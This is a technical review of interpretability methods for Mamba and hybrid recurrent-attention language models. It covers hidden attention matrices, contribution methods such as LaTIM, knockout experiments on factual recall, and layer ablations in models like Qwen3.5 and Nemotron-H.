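Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, substituted each state into the next. If the state starts empty, then $h_1 = \bar B_1 x_1$, $h_2 = \bar A_2 \bar B_1 x_1 + \bar B_2 x_2$, and so on. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the weight of input $j$ in output $i$ is

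$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar A_k\Big) \bar B_j \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

These numbers form the hidden attention matrix. $\bar B_j$ acts like a key and $C_i$ like a query, and the product of the $\bar A$ matrices between them determines how much input $j$ has decayed by position $i$.

Take a channel whose state is a single number, with made-up values for three tokens:

| Token | $\bar A$ | $\bar B$ | $C$ |
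|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (no earlier state) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1 | 2 |

In the third output, token 1 has a weight of 2 × (0.8 × 0.5) × 1 = 0.8, token 2 has 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, and token 3 has 2 × (−1) = −2, with no decay. The full matrix is

$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 2 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 3.2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the inputs 3, 1 and 2, the bottom row gives 2.4 + 3.2 − 4 = 1.6. The recurrence also gives 1.6, because the state goes from 3 to 3.5 to 0.8 and $C_3$ doubles the final state.

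### How the matrix differs from an attention pattern

As in a left-to-right transformer, the entries above the diagonal are zero and the others depend on the text. But Mamba doesn't apply a softmax, so the rows don't have to sum to 1 (here they sum to 1, 2.5 and 2), and the entries can be negative. The −2 means a larger third input lowers the third output. In a transformer, only the value vector can reverse the sign of a contribution. A Mamba channel can also output almost nothing by making a whole row small, so it doesn't need an attention sink for that purpose.

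In a transformer, a token with a high score lowers the weights of all other tokens by the same factor, wherever they are. In Mamba, a token with a small $\bar A_k$ shrinks only the weights of earlier tokens. If $\bar A_2$ in the example were 0.1, token 1's weight in the third output would fall from 0.8 to 0.16, but token 2's would stay at 3.2.

Ali and colleagues use this kind of forgetting to argue that Mamba is more expressive than attention. They prove that one Mamba channel can count the consecutive ones at the end of a binary sequence, because a zero can wipe its state, but that one attention head cannot. They also prove that a channel can express anything a head can, but only for attention without the softmax. The counting proof assumes that the head's inputs are single numbers with no information about position. So we can't conclude much from either result about which full-sized model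 can do more.

The number of matrices is a practical problem. The small Mamba-based vision model that Ali and colleagues examine has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, while the similar vision transformer they compare it with has three heads. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) note that nobody could inspect all the maps of a Mamba language model with 370 million parameters. Each of its 48 layers runs the recurrence on 2,048 channels, giving nearly 100,000 matrices for one text. The channels of a layer differ only in their decay and step sizes, so their matrices have a common pattern, and Ali and colleagues average them. But positive and negative entries can cancel. If one channel has an entry of 1 and another has −1, the average is 0, although both channels pass on the token's information.

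In the researchers' plots, Mamba's matrices looked much like Pythia's attention patterns, with links between distant tokens appearing mostly in the deeper layers. But they plotted absolute values and rescaled each matrix, which removed the signs and made some columns with little activity look stronger. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) shows more blur in its maps of heads that gather information from the last token of each segment of a prompt. In Mamba-based models, these heads attended to the right tokens but also to their neighbors, which the paper attributes to the compression of the text into a state.

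### The convolution, the gate and the normalization

Before the recurrence, a Mamba layer uses a short convolution to mix each token with the few before it, then applies the SiLU activation, $\text{SiLU}(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. After the recurrence, a gate multiplies the output at each position by numbers computed from that position's vector, and Mamba-2 adds a normalization step. The hidden attention matrix includes none of these steps. Because of the convolution, its column for token $j$ refers to a blend of token $j$ and the few tokens before it.

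Suppose the convolution in the example adds half of each input to half of the previous one. The weights in the third output then change from (0.8, 3.2, −2) to (2.0, 0.6, −1), so token 1 has the largest weight instead of token 2. A gate of 0.1 at that position would shrink all three weights to a tenth without changing their order.

Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write these steps as matrices too and multiply them together:

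$$H = G\,\alpha\,S\,K$$

Each row of $K$ contains the convolution's filter, shifted to match the row's position. The diagonal matrices $S$ and $G$ contain the sigmoid values and the gate values, respectively. For Mamba-2, another diagonal matrix in front applies the normalization. The formula leaves out bias terms and the layers that mix channels but not tokens.

The same approach works for other models that replace attention with a recurrence, including Griffin, RetNet, HGRN and RWKV. RWKV's core weights are closer to attention than Mamba's because they are exponentials divided by their total, so they are positive and sum to 1. Their decay also depends on distance, not on the tokens in between. Wolf and colleagues ignore one part of RWKV's mixing between neighboring tokens, so their version for that model is less complete.

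Even the fuller matrix treats $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ as fixed, as the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku did with attention patterns, so it shows what information moved but not why. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) studied a task where this matters. A prompt lists pairs such as *A 6 B 3 C 7*, then repeats *C*, and the model must answer *7*. The paper identified a mechanism in which the convolution places each token beside its predecessor, so the recurrence can store *7* under the key *C*. When *C* appears again, its query matches that key.

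This is what an induction head does, and it needs only one layer because the convolution replaces the previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues had given one-layer transformers a similar ability by mixing each key with the one before it. The hidden attention matrix would show a large entry from the second *C* to *7*. It would not show that the match depends on the first *C*, even if the matrix included the convolution, because the first *C* affects the match through $\bar B$.

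### Computing contributions instead of weights

Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, computes the vector that each token adds at another position, which is the contribution in the sense used for attention heads. In slightly simplified form,

$$T_i(x_j) = W_O\,(z_i \odot v_{i \leftarrow j})$$

where $v_{i \leftarrow j}$ contains everything that token $j$ sends to position $i$ through the convolution and the recurrence, $z_i$ is the gate and $W_O$ the output matrix. The vector covers all channels at once, so nobody has to average thousands of signed matrices. LaTIM then reduces each vector to a single score, either by taking its length or by applying ALTI, which measures how close the vector comes to the full output.

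The SiLU activation prevents an exact split between tokens because it acts on the sum that the convolution produces, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If one token supplies 2 and its neighbor −2, the sum is 0 and SiLU outputs 0. LaTIM applies SiLU to each part and gets 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52. Pitorro and Treviso also tried Taylor expansions of SiLU, but these had larger errors. Wolf and colleagues' matrix avoids the mismatch by treating the sigmoid in SiLU as a fixed multiplier, here 0.5, which gives 1 and −1, but this ignores how both tokens helped determine the multiplier.

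The alternative is to remove SiLU from the model. Pitorro and Treviso continued training a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 on about a billion tokens of web text while phasing out SiLU, then trained it to translate German into English. The table gives the average gap between the real layer output and the sum of LaTIM's contributions, and two scores described below it.

| Activation | Translation quality | Alignment error | Gap, early / middle / late layers |
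|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 0.46 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| ReLU | 82.8 | 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.83 / 1.07 |
| SiLU, extra training | 83.6 | 0.46 | 0.21 / 0.43 / 0.54 |
| SiLU, no extra training | 83.4 | 0.47 | 0.21 / 0.45 / 0.57 |

Alignment error measures how badly the highlighted links between the two languages match a reference alignment, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, and higher is better. Without the activation, the contributions add up exactly, and COMET is only 0.3 points lower than for the model with the same extra training, but alignment error is no lower. Either something other than the approximation limited LaTIM's maps, or alignment error is too coarse to show the difference.

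Contributions that add up to a layer's output also don't necessarily explain the model's prediction. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in video classifiers built from Mamba layers. It splits the state at the one position the classifier reads into a part for each token, then returns credit to neighboring tokens according to the convolution's weights. This needs only one row of the matrix, whereas storing the full matrix takes memory quadratic in the sequence length. The split is exact, but the step from there to the predicted class's score is a first-order estimate, because later layers transform the output of earlier ones.

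### Tests with known answers

Pitorro and Treviso trained small eight-layer models to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. To copy a token, the model must get the token's identity from the original, so a good map should connect each copied token to its source. They ranked all pairs of tokens by their scores and computed the average precision, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every other pair. They also measured alignment error on hand-aligned German–English sentences.

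The table compares LaTIM with the averaged hidden attention, a gradient-based version of it, and MambaLRP. MambaLRP passes the prediction's score backward through the network layer by layer and exists only for the first version of Mamba.

| Method | Copying precision, Mamba-1 | Copying precision, Mamba-2 | Alignment error, Mamba-1 370M | Alignment error, Mamba-2 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
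| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.47 | – |
| LaTIM, length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

LaTIM did better than hidden attention in every comparison. On copying, its length score raised average precision from 0.49 to 0.86 in Mamba-2, but only from 0.36 to 0.41 in Mamba-1. On two other translation datasets, alignment error was 0.35 to 0.49 for LaTIM's length score and 0.69 to 0.80 for hidden attention, though the reference alignments came from an automatic aligner.

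The right answers in the copying test are less certain than they look. The models' maps showed links beside the exact source token as well as on it, so Pitorro and Treviso counted both as correct. This rule barely penalizes a map that blurs neighboring tokens. They also took the copying maps from the layer where they had seen copying. For translation, they reported the best layer for every method except MambaLRP, which combines all layers. This makes MambaLRP's error of 0.47 more impressive than a direct comparison with LaTIM's 0.44 suggests. When LaTIM combined all layers, its error on the same sentences and model was 0.69.

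The study didn't include Wolf and colleagues' fuller matrix, so it cannot show how much of LaTIM's advantage comes from accounting for the convolution and gate and how much comes from using vectors instead of an average over channels.

In retrieval tasks, we know the correct answer but not what the correct attention map looks like. In one such task, Mamba-2 had to find the number that belonged to a given key in a text of 1,024 tokens. Models from 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters succeeded at least 99 percent of the time with one key, but only 28 to 60 percent with four. In an example where the 370-million-parameter model gave the number of the wrong key, LaTIM highlighted only that number and the correct one. Hidden attention also highlighted unhelpful words such as *mentioned*. LaTIM's map is more plausible, but no one blocked the highlighted tokens to see whether the answer changed.

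The errors also don't follow simple decay. With two keys, the same model found the right number 65.4 percent of the time when its key came first and 47.3 percent when it came second. Another task was to name the three most frequent made-up words in a text. There, LaTIM gave the first few occurrences of a word far higher scores than later ones. Pitorro and Treviso suggest this is why the model counts badly.

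### Blacking out parts of an image

Ali and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues tested their maps by removing what the maps marked as important. They blacked out between 10 and 90 percent of an image's pixels and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's accuracy. A low area is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first, since accuracy should collapse, and a high area is good when the least relevant are removed first. Each cell in the table gives both results, in that order.

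| How the map combines layers | Mamba, core only | Mamba, fuller matrix | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of layers | 17.3 / 34.0 | 13.3 / 47.7 | 20.7 / 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 / 41.9 | 12.8 / 50.0 | 20.6 / 43.5 |
| With gradients | 16.6 / 39.6 | 11.4 / 51.3 | 15.4 / 48.1 |

The fuller matrix beat the core matrix in all six comparisons. Both matrices came from the same kind of model, so this is good evidence that the added parts make the map more faithful. The comparison with the transformer is weaker evidence. Ali and colleagues warn that Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches, which would lower both numbers regardless of the map's quality.

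To find out which parts mattered, Wolf and colleagues compared the maps with outlines of the main object in each image. The overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 62.5 percent for the fuller matrix and 53.2 percent for the core alone. Leaving out SiLU lowered the fuller matrix's score by only 0.1 points. Leaving out the gate lowered it to 55.8 percent, and leaving out the convolution lowered it to 50.6 percent, which is worse than the core alone. The gate thus helps only if the map also includes the convolution. However, maps score higher on this test when they cover the object, and a classifier may also use the background.

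Wolf and colleagues also used the maps to improve prompts for larger Mamba models, adding explanations from a smaller one. On a sarcasm-recognition test, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 44.5 percent without the explanations, 53.1 percent with those from the core matrix and 56.2 percent with those from the fuller one. They don't report a comparison using randomly chosen words, so some of the gain may come from the longer prompt.

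### Comparing maps with human gaze

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared maps from three types of image classifier with recordings of where people looked on bird photographs, chest X-rays and face photographs. The Vision Mamba maps come from MambaLRP, not the hidden attention matrix. The table gives the overlap between map and gaze (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 means identical), their correlation across pixels, and the classifier's accuracy.

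| Images | ResNet-50 (Score-CAM maps) | Vision transformer | Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.57 / 0.69 / 84.5% | 0.54 / 0.60 / 87.6% | 0.34 / 0.13 / 84.3% |
| X-rays | 0.74 / 0.35 / 78.5% | 0.48 / 0.16 / 81.3% | 0.82 / −0.01 / 63.6% |
| Faces | 0.63 / 0.71 / 96.3% | 0.54 / 0.46 / 97.9% | 0.36 / −0.11 / 97.2% |

On X-rays, Vision Mamba had the highest overlap with the radiologist's gaze and the lowest accuracy. On birds and faces, its maps agreed least with human gaze, yet it classified about as well as the other networks. Agreement with gaze was therefore a poor indicator of how well a model had learned its task.

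Stefani and colleagues interpret the X-ray result as a map that covers the right region but has the wrong intensities within it. The near-zero correlation makes that unlikely. Two maps confined to the same small region would normally correlate, because both would be close to zero everywhere else. If both maps were spread over most of the image, one would expect high overlap without correlation.

The choice of explanation method also affects the result. For the same ResNet-50 on the same X-rays, overlap was 0.74 with Score-CAM and 0.55 with Grad-CAM. The researchers also set all negative values in the MambaLRP maps to zero, because gaze has no equivalent of evidence against an answer. The gaze recordings for the X-rays came from a single radiologist.

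Agreement with gaze shows that a map is plausible, but not that it is faithful. If a classifier relied on a label printed in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the label and would not match the radiologist's gaze. Stefani and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that they are measuring how far models differ from people, not ranking models by how human they look.

### Does Mamba have attention?

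Whether Mamba is an attention model depends partly on the definition. Wolf and colleagues count any model that mixes the vectors of different tokens with weights that depend on those vectors. Mamba qualifies, unlike earlier state-space models with fixed weights. This is a real difference between the architectures, and the algebra for recovering an attention matrix holds for the core of the layer.

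The recall mechanism that Koren and colleagues found also supports the comparison. It stores values under keys and retrieves them with a query. Their simplified Mamba layer is a convolution followed by a form of attention without softmax. On the recall task, a large entry in the matrix corresponds to a match between a key and a query, as in a transformer.

But Mamba never computes the entries of this matrix. A transformer computes a number for each pair of tokens and uses it, so an experimenter can change one number without changing the others. In Mamba, the entries share factors, so changing one factor can change several entries. In the three-token example, changing $\bar A_2$ alters token 1's weight in both the second and third outputs, changing $\bar B_1$ alters a whole column, and changing $C_3$ alters a whole row. To change a single entry, an experimenter has to write out the matrix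 and use it in place of the recurrence, as knockout experiments on Mamba do.

The model carries information from one token to the next in its state, and the state's limited size explains failures that a plot of the matrix can hide. Koren and colleagues derive that a layer can recall facts reliably only if the size of its state grows in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In a smaller state, the keys are no longer distinct, so a query also retrieves a little of every other value. A hundred unrelated values with matrix entries of 0.1 can add up to a vector about as long as one value with an entry of 1. The answer could then be wrong even though the brightest entry in the plot is still at the right token.

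Koren and colleagues could also read the stored facts directly from the state. The raw state of a trained model showed no clear pattern, but when they used the model's weights to translate it back into tokens, it closely resembled a table matching each key to its value. Their detailed theory applies to single-layer models without gates or activations, and it fits full Mamba layers only after they adjust a constant. Still, at least for recall, the state shows what the model has stored before any query arrives, whereas a row of the matrix shows only what one position retrieves.

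## Blocking information flow in models without attention

Setting entries of Mamba's hidden attention matrix to zero amounts to attention knockout in a model without attention. The results match those from transformers on where information about a subject travels, but a column of the matrix doesn't correspond to exactly one token, so small effects are hard to interpret. Hybrid models, which combine a few attention layers with many recurrent ones, do have attention weights, but the recurrent layers can determine where the attention goes.

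### One connection or all of them

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, doubted that anyone could cut a single connection cleanly. Mamba's convolution mixes each token with up to three earlier ones before the recurrence, so in "Beats Music is owned by", the recurrence receives some information from *Music* at the positions of *is*, *owned* and *by*. Removing the matrix entry from *Music* to the last position doesn't remove that information, and the SiLU activation after the convolution prevents an exact calculation of what else to subtract. When Sharma and colleagues removed single entries from Mamba-2.8B, the model could often still copy the blocked token and use it to recall facts.

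They therefore replaced the token's pre-convolution vector with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten neighboring layers at a time. This closes every route from the token to the last position in those layers, but it also blocks the token from all other later positions.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set the single entries to zero anyway, in windows of nine layers. They argue that this simple method works, citing as evidence that it reproduces patterns known from transformers. This gives some confidence in the large effects, but it doesn't show that the cuts blocked all the information they targeted. Because some information can leak through, a small drop could mean that it took another route, while a large drop is still good evidence that a connection matters.

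Knockout is cleaner in Mamba in one respect. There is no softmax, so zeroing an entry removes one contribution without changing the other weights in that layer.

### Facts in Mamba and GPT-2

Endy and colleagues used 672 facts from CounterFact that all their models completed correctly. The table shows how the probability of the right answer changed as they moved the window up through the layers.

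| Blocked from the last position | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Falls in late-middle layers | Falls in late-middle layers | Falls in late-middle layers |
| Relation words | Falls in late layers, then rises | Falls in late layers, then rises | Falls in early layers |
| First token | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Last token itself | Falls in late layers, then rises toward 1 | Little change | Little change |

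The result for the subject is the most reliable. In both versions of Mamba, the sensitive layers lie about 70 percent of the way through the network. Sharma and colleagues, using a coarser method and a different set of 700 facts, found a drop at the same depth, in layers 43 to 48 of Mamba-2.8B's 64. They also found an earlier drop, probably because the model first has to combine the tokens of a name. Endy and colleagues' test could not detect this step because it blocked only connections to the last position.

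The same difference may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about the relation words. In Sharma and colleagues' test, blocking the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 50 percent, with the largest effect in early-middle layers rather than late ones. Information about the relation could pass between these words in those layers and reach the last position only in later ones. The convolution also makes the result harder to interpret, because in a short prompt the words after the subject carry some information about it, so blocking them may block that information too.

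Mamba lacks a first-token effect partly because of how the intervention works. Blocking GPT-2's attention sink shifts the sink's large weight to other tokens, while zeroing an entry in Mamba doesn't redistribute any weight. Endy and colleagues also connect the effect to normalized attention, and they found it in nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models they tested.

### A probability close to 1

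Surprisingly, blocking the last position of Mamba-1 from itself in late layers pushed the right answer's probability close to 1, whatever it had been before. The probability also rose markedly in Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model with the Mamba-1 design. Using a window of one layer, Endy and colleagues traced the jump to the last layer, but they don't explain it.

Setting a number to zero can't supply a fact, and no layers remain after the last one to retrieve it. More likely, the knockout raised the probability of the token that was already ranked first. Endy and colleagues had selected facts that the models got right, so raising the probability of any top-ranked token would look like better recall. The part of the last layer that they removed may normally suppress the top-ranked token, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Alternatively, this part may never be zero in normal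 use, and setting it to zero may push the logits too far apart. Repeating the knockout on prompts that the model gets wrong would help test whether the effect depends on recall. If the wrong answer's probability also jumped to 1, the effect would have little to do with facts.

The jump is a reason to be cautious about the measure. If a knockout can raise a probability to 1 without adding information, another could lower a probability just by making the model less confident in general. Checking whether the right answer still outranks a plausible wrong one would help distinguish this effect from a loss of information. This concern applies less to the subject result, because it appears in every model and Sharma and colleagues found it using averages instead of zeros.

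### Slow and fast channels

Endy and colleagues also compared the slowest-decaying third of each layer's channels, which they call context-dependent features, with the fastest-decaying third. Blocking the subject in the slow channels alone did nearly as much damage as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fast channels did little or none.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. A channel that keeps half of its state at each step retains about 0.1 percent after ten tokens, so its matrix entry is almost zero even without blocking, while a channel that keeps 99 percent retains about 90 percent. The more informative result is that the slow channels stood out only for the subject. For the relation words, the first token and the last token, blocking slow channels had much the same effect as blocking fast ones.

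### Names stored one position late

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 370-million-parameter model without using the hidden matrix. They gave it a harder version of the *Mary* and *John* task. The first sentence of one prompt introduces "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren". In the second sentence, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model should answer *Lucas*.

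To find which layers must move information between tokens, they replaced the input to every layer's convolution with vectors from a prompt with a different name. They then restored the original inputs one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Of the model's 48 layers, numbered from 0, layers 15 and 39 were in every set they found, and layer 39 was always restored first.

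In layer 39, the convolution shifts the information about each name so that it enters the recurrence one position after the name. When the researchers replaced the convolution's inputs separately at that position, only the input from the preceding token mattered. A plot of this layer's hidden matrix would therefore highlight the comma after *Isaac*, and zeroing the entry for *Isaac* would probably do little. This is an example of the problem Sharma and colleagues had anticipated.

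Ensign and Garriga-Alonso confirmed the location by editing the vectors there. They averaged the vectors that each name produced at the shifted position, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The model then favored the new name more than 95 percent of the time. Averages from the three names in the first sentence were interchangeable, but they worked poorly in the second sentence, so earlier layers must already have treated repeated names differently. The researchers don't know why the shift happens or what those earlier layers do.

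### Gathering and aggregating

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* describes a two-step mechanism that appears in both transformers and Mamba models. When a prompt lists answer options on separate lines, a gather head collects information about each option at the line break that ends it. A later aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks and copies information from the one that ends the correct option. Because the aggregate head attends only to line breaks, a plot of its attention shows which option was chosen but not which words made that option correct.

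The paper reports testing this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B still scored 66 percent when cut down to its first 18 layers, with only one head left in each of the last two layers. Removing either of these heads reduced the score to about 25 percent, which is what guessing would get. The full model depended on them less. When it had to look up a value in a list of 20 pairs, its accuracy was 85.6 percent with all its heads, 76 percent without the gather head and 62 percent without the aggregate head.

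The researchers also ran the reverse of a knockout test. They let the gather heads connect only tokens within one option, let the aggregate heads read only the line breaks, and blocked everything else in those heads. The reduced versions of Llama and two Mamba models matched the MMLU scores of the unmodified models, so the entries that fit the proposed mechanism were enough for the task. This result supports the hidden matrix more strongly than a drop after a knockout does, because damage alone could not produce it.

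Mamba models need more heads or channels than Llama to preserve most of their score. One aggregate head preserved 98 percent of Llama's score, while a Mamba-2 model needed two heads to preserve 95 percent and Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to preserve 86 percent. In a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama layer by layer, restoring Llama's own layer 17 raised the score from 33 to 50 percent, and restoring only one head of that layer raised it to 44 percent. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) builds on this result by using ablations to choose which attention heads to keep when converting a transformer into a hybrid.

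### Removing layers from hybrid models

Attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, so many recent models use it in only a few layers. The others are recurrent layers such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, which store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for example, has one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, turned off attention heads in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba. With all heads off, none of the models could find the needle, a piece of information placed in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Keeping about 15 percent of the heads on was enough for near-perfect retrieval.

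In the smaller RecurrentGemma, they also edited the weights while the model wrote its answer. Deleting the weights on the needle lowered the score from 50.3 to 3.7 percent, and deleting all the other weights raised it to 85.7 percent. But when they kept only the needle and gave all its tokens the same weight, the score was again 3.7 percent, so the model needed the exact pattern of weights as well as access to the right sentence.

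Zamba2-7B, a hybrid built mostly from Mamba-2 layers, behaved similarly in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. Blocking the last position's attention in nine heads reduced its MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while its scores on general-knowledge tests stayed at about 70 percent. The intact Mamba-2 layers did not make up for the loss.

Removing the recurrent layers does more harm to ordinary text prediction. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, measured this with perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse:

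| Model | Perplexity without recurrence | Perplexity without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 35,200 times higher | 82 times higher |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 53 times higher | 3.2 times higher |

The comparison in Qwen is uneven because the model has 18 recurrent layers and only 6 attention layers, and each removal also took out a feedforward part. Falcon-H1 is a fairer test because it runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer, and the difference there is in the same direction. The benchmark scores are less informative. Removing either kind of layer from Qwen reduced MMLU to about chance, but removing the same number of random layers lowered scores just as much across five benchmarks.

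Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two kinds of memory without removing any layers. After Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 had read a context, they kept only the keys and values stored for attention or only the recurrent state. The models retained 64 to 98 percent of their exact-retrieval accuracy with the keys and values alone, and none with the state alone. They answered in the right language 70 to 80 percent of the time with the state alone, but only 1 percent of the time with the keys and values alone. When the researchers combined the keys and values from one context with the state from another, the answer took its content from the first and its language from the second. An attention map could therefore show where the model found a fact without showing why it answered in a particular language.

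### Recurrent layers that build the query

Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Removing attention can't establish this, because it shows only that attention is necessary for retrieval, and recurrence may be necessary too.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested the recurrent layers directly. Their prompts listed eight pairs, such as *mango=wood*, and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval first appears at one attention layer, which they call the reader. They removed the output of each block of neighboring recurrent layers. They also replaced a block's output at the last position with its output from a prompt that asked about a different key, to see whether the model would answer the other question instead. The table gives the results as shares of prompts.

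| Model | Recurrent layers | Correct without first block | Correct without block before reader | Redirected by transplanting that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Granite-4.0-H 1B | Mamba-2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite-4.0-H 7B (two readers) | Mamba-2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Replacing the first block in Qwen3.5-9B with a linear map that treats each token separately restored full accuracy, so this task doesn't need that block to move information between tokens. The block before the reader supplies the reader's query. The reader attended most to the right pair in only about half of the prompts when Zeng and colleagues computed its query without this block, but in all of them when they computed its keys without it. Copying only this block's recurrent state from the other prompt, just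 before the last token, also redirected 99 percent of answers.

The reader's attention map therefore shows which pair the model looks up, but not the recurrent computation that selected it. The map can also be misleading about what the answer depends on. Removing the block before the reader in Qwen3.5-9B reduced the reader's attention to the right pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but every answer was still correct because later attention layers found the pair instead. As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, ablation alone would have made an important component look unnecessary. The transplants showed its role, at least for short artificial lists.

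The computation seems similar across designs. Zeng and colleagues replaced this block in the smaller Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using linear maps to translate between the models' vectors. Accuracy was 92 percent with the replacement, 1 percent with no block, and 24 percent with a linear map alone.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) used questions that require two steps. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must first identify Alice and then find her location. In four hybrid models, recurrent layers carried the information about Alice to an attention layer, which used it to look up the garden. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95 percent of this second step on one version of the task, although only 4 of its 52 layers are attention layers.

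Kale and colleagues tested whether the recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also look up a location. At the end of the prompt, they replaced these layers' memories with memories from a text in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, so that Alice was in the kitchen. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of *kitchen* over *garden* by an average of 2.7, compared with using memories from a text without the swap. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects.

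The swap rarely changed the model's first choice, because attention had already put *garden* well ahead. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's update at the final position, the swap made *kitchen* the top answer in an additional 22 percent of stories in Nemotron-H. The recurrent layers can therefore retrieve a location themselves, but attention normally has more influence on the answer. The swap doesn't alter any attention map, because it happens after the last attention layer.

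Three of the seven hybrids tested showed no such effect. One was RecurrentGemma-9B, whose state has no keys for a query to match. This is consistent with Michalak and Abreu, who found no retrieval without attention in that model. The other two use Mamba-2, so the layer design doesn't determine whether a hybrid retrieves this way. The effect also depends on the kind of information, since Nemotron-H showed it for places but not for numbers.
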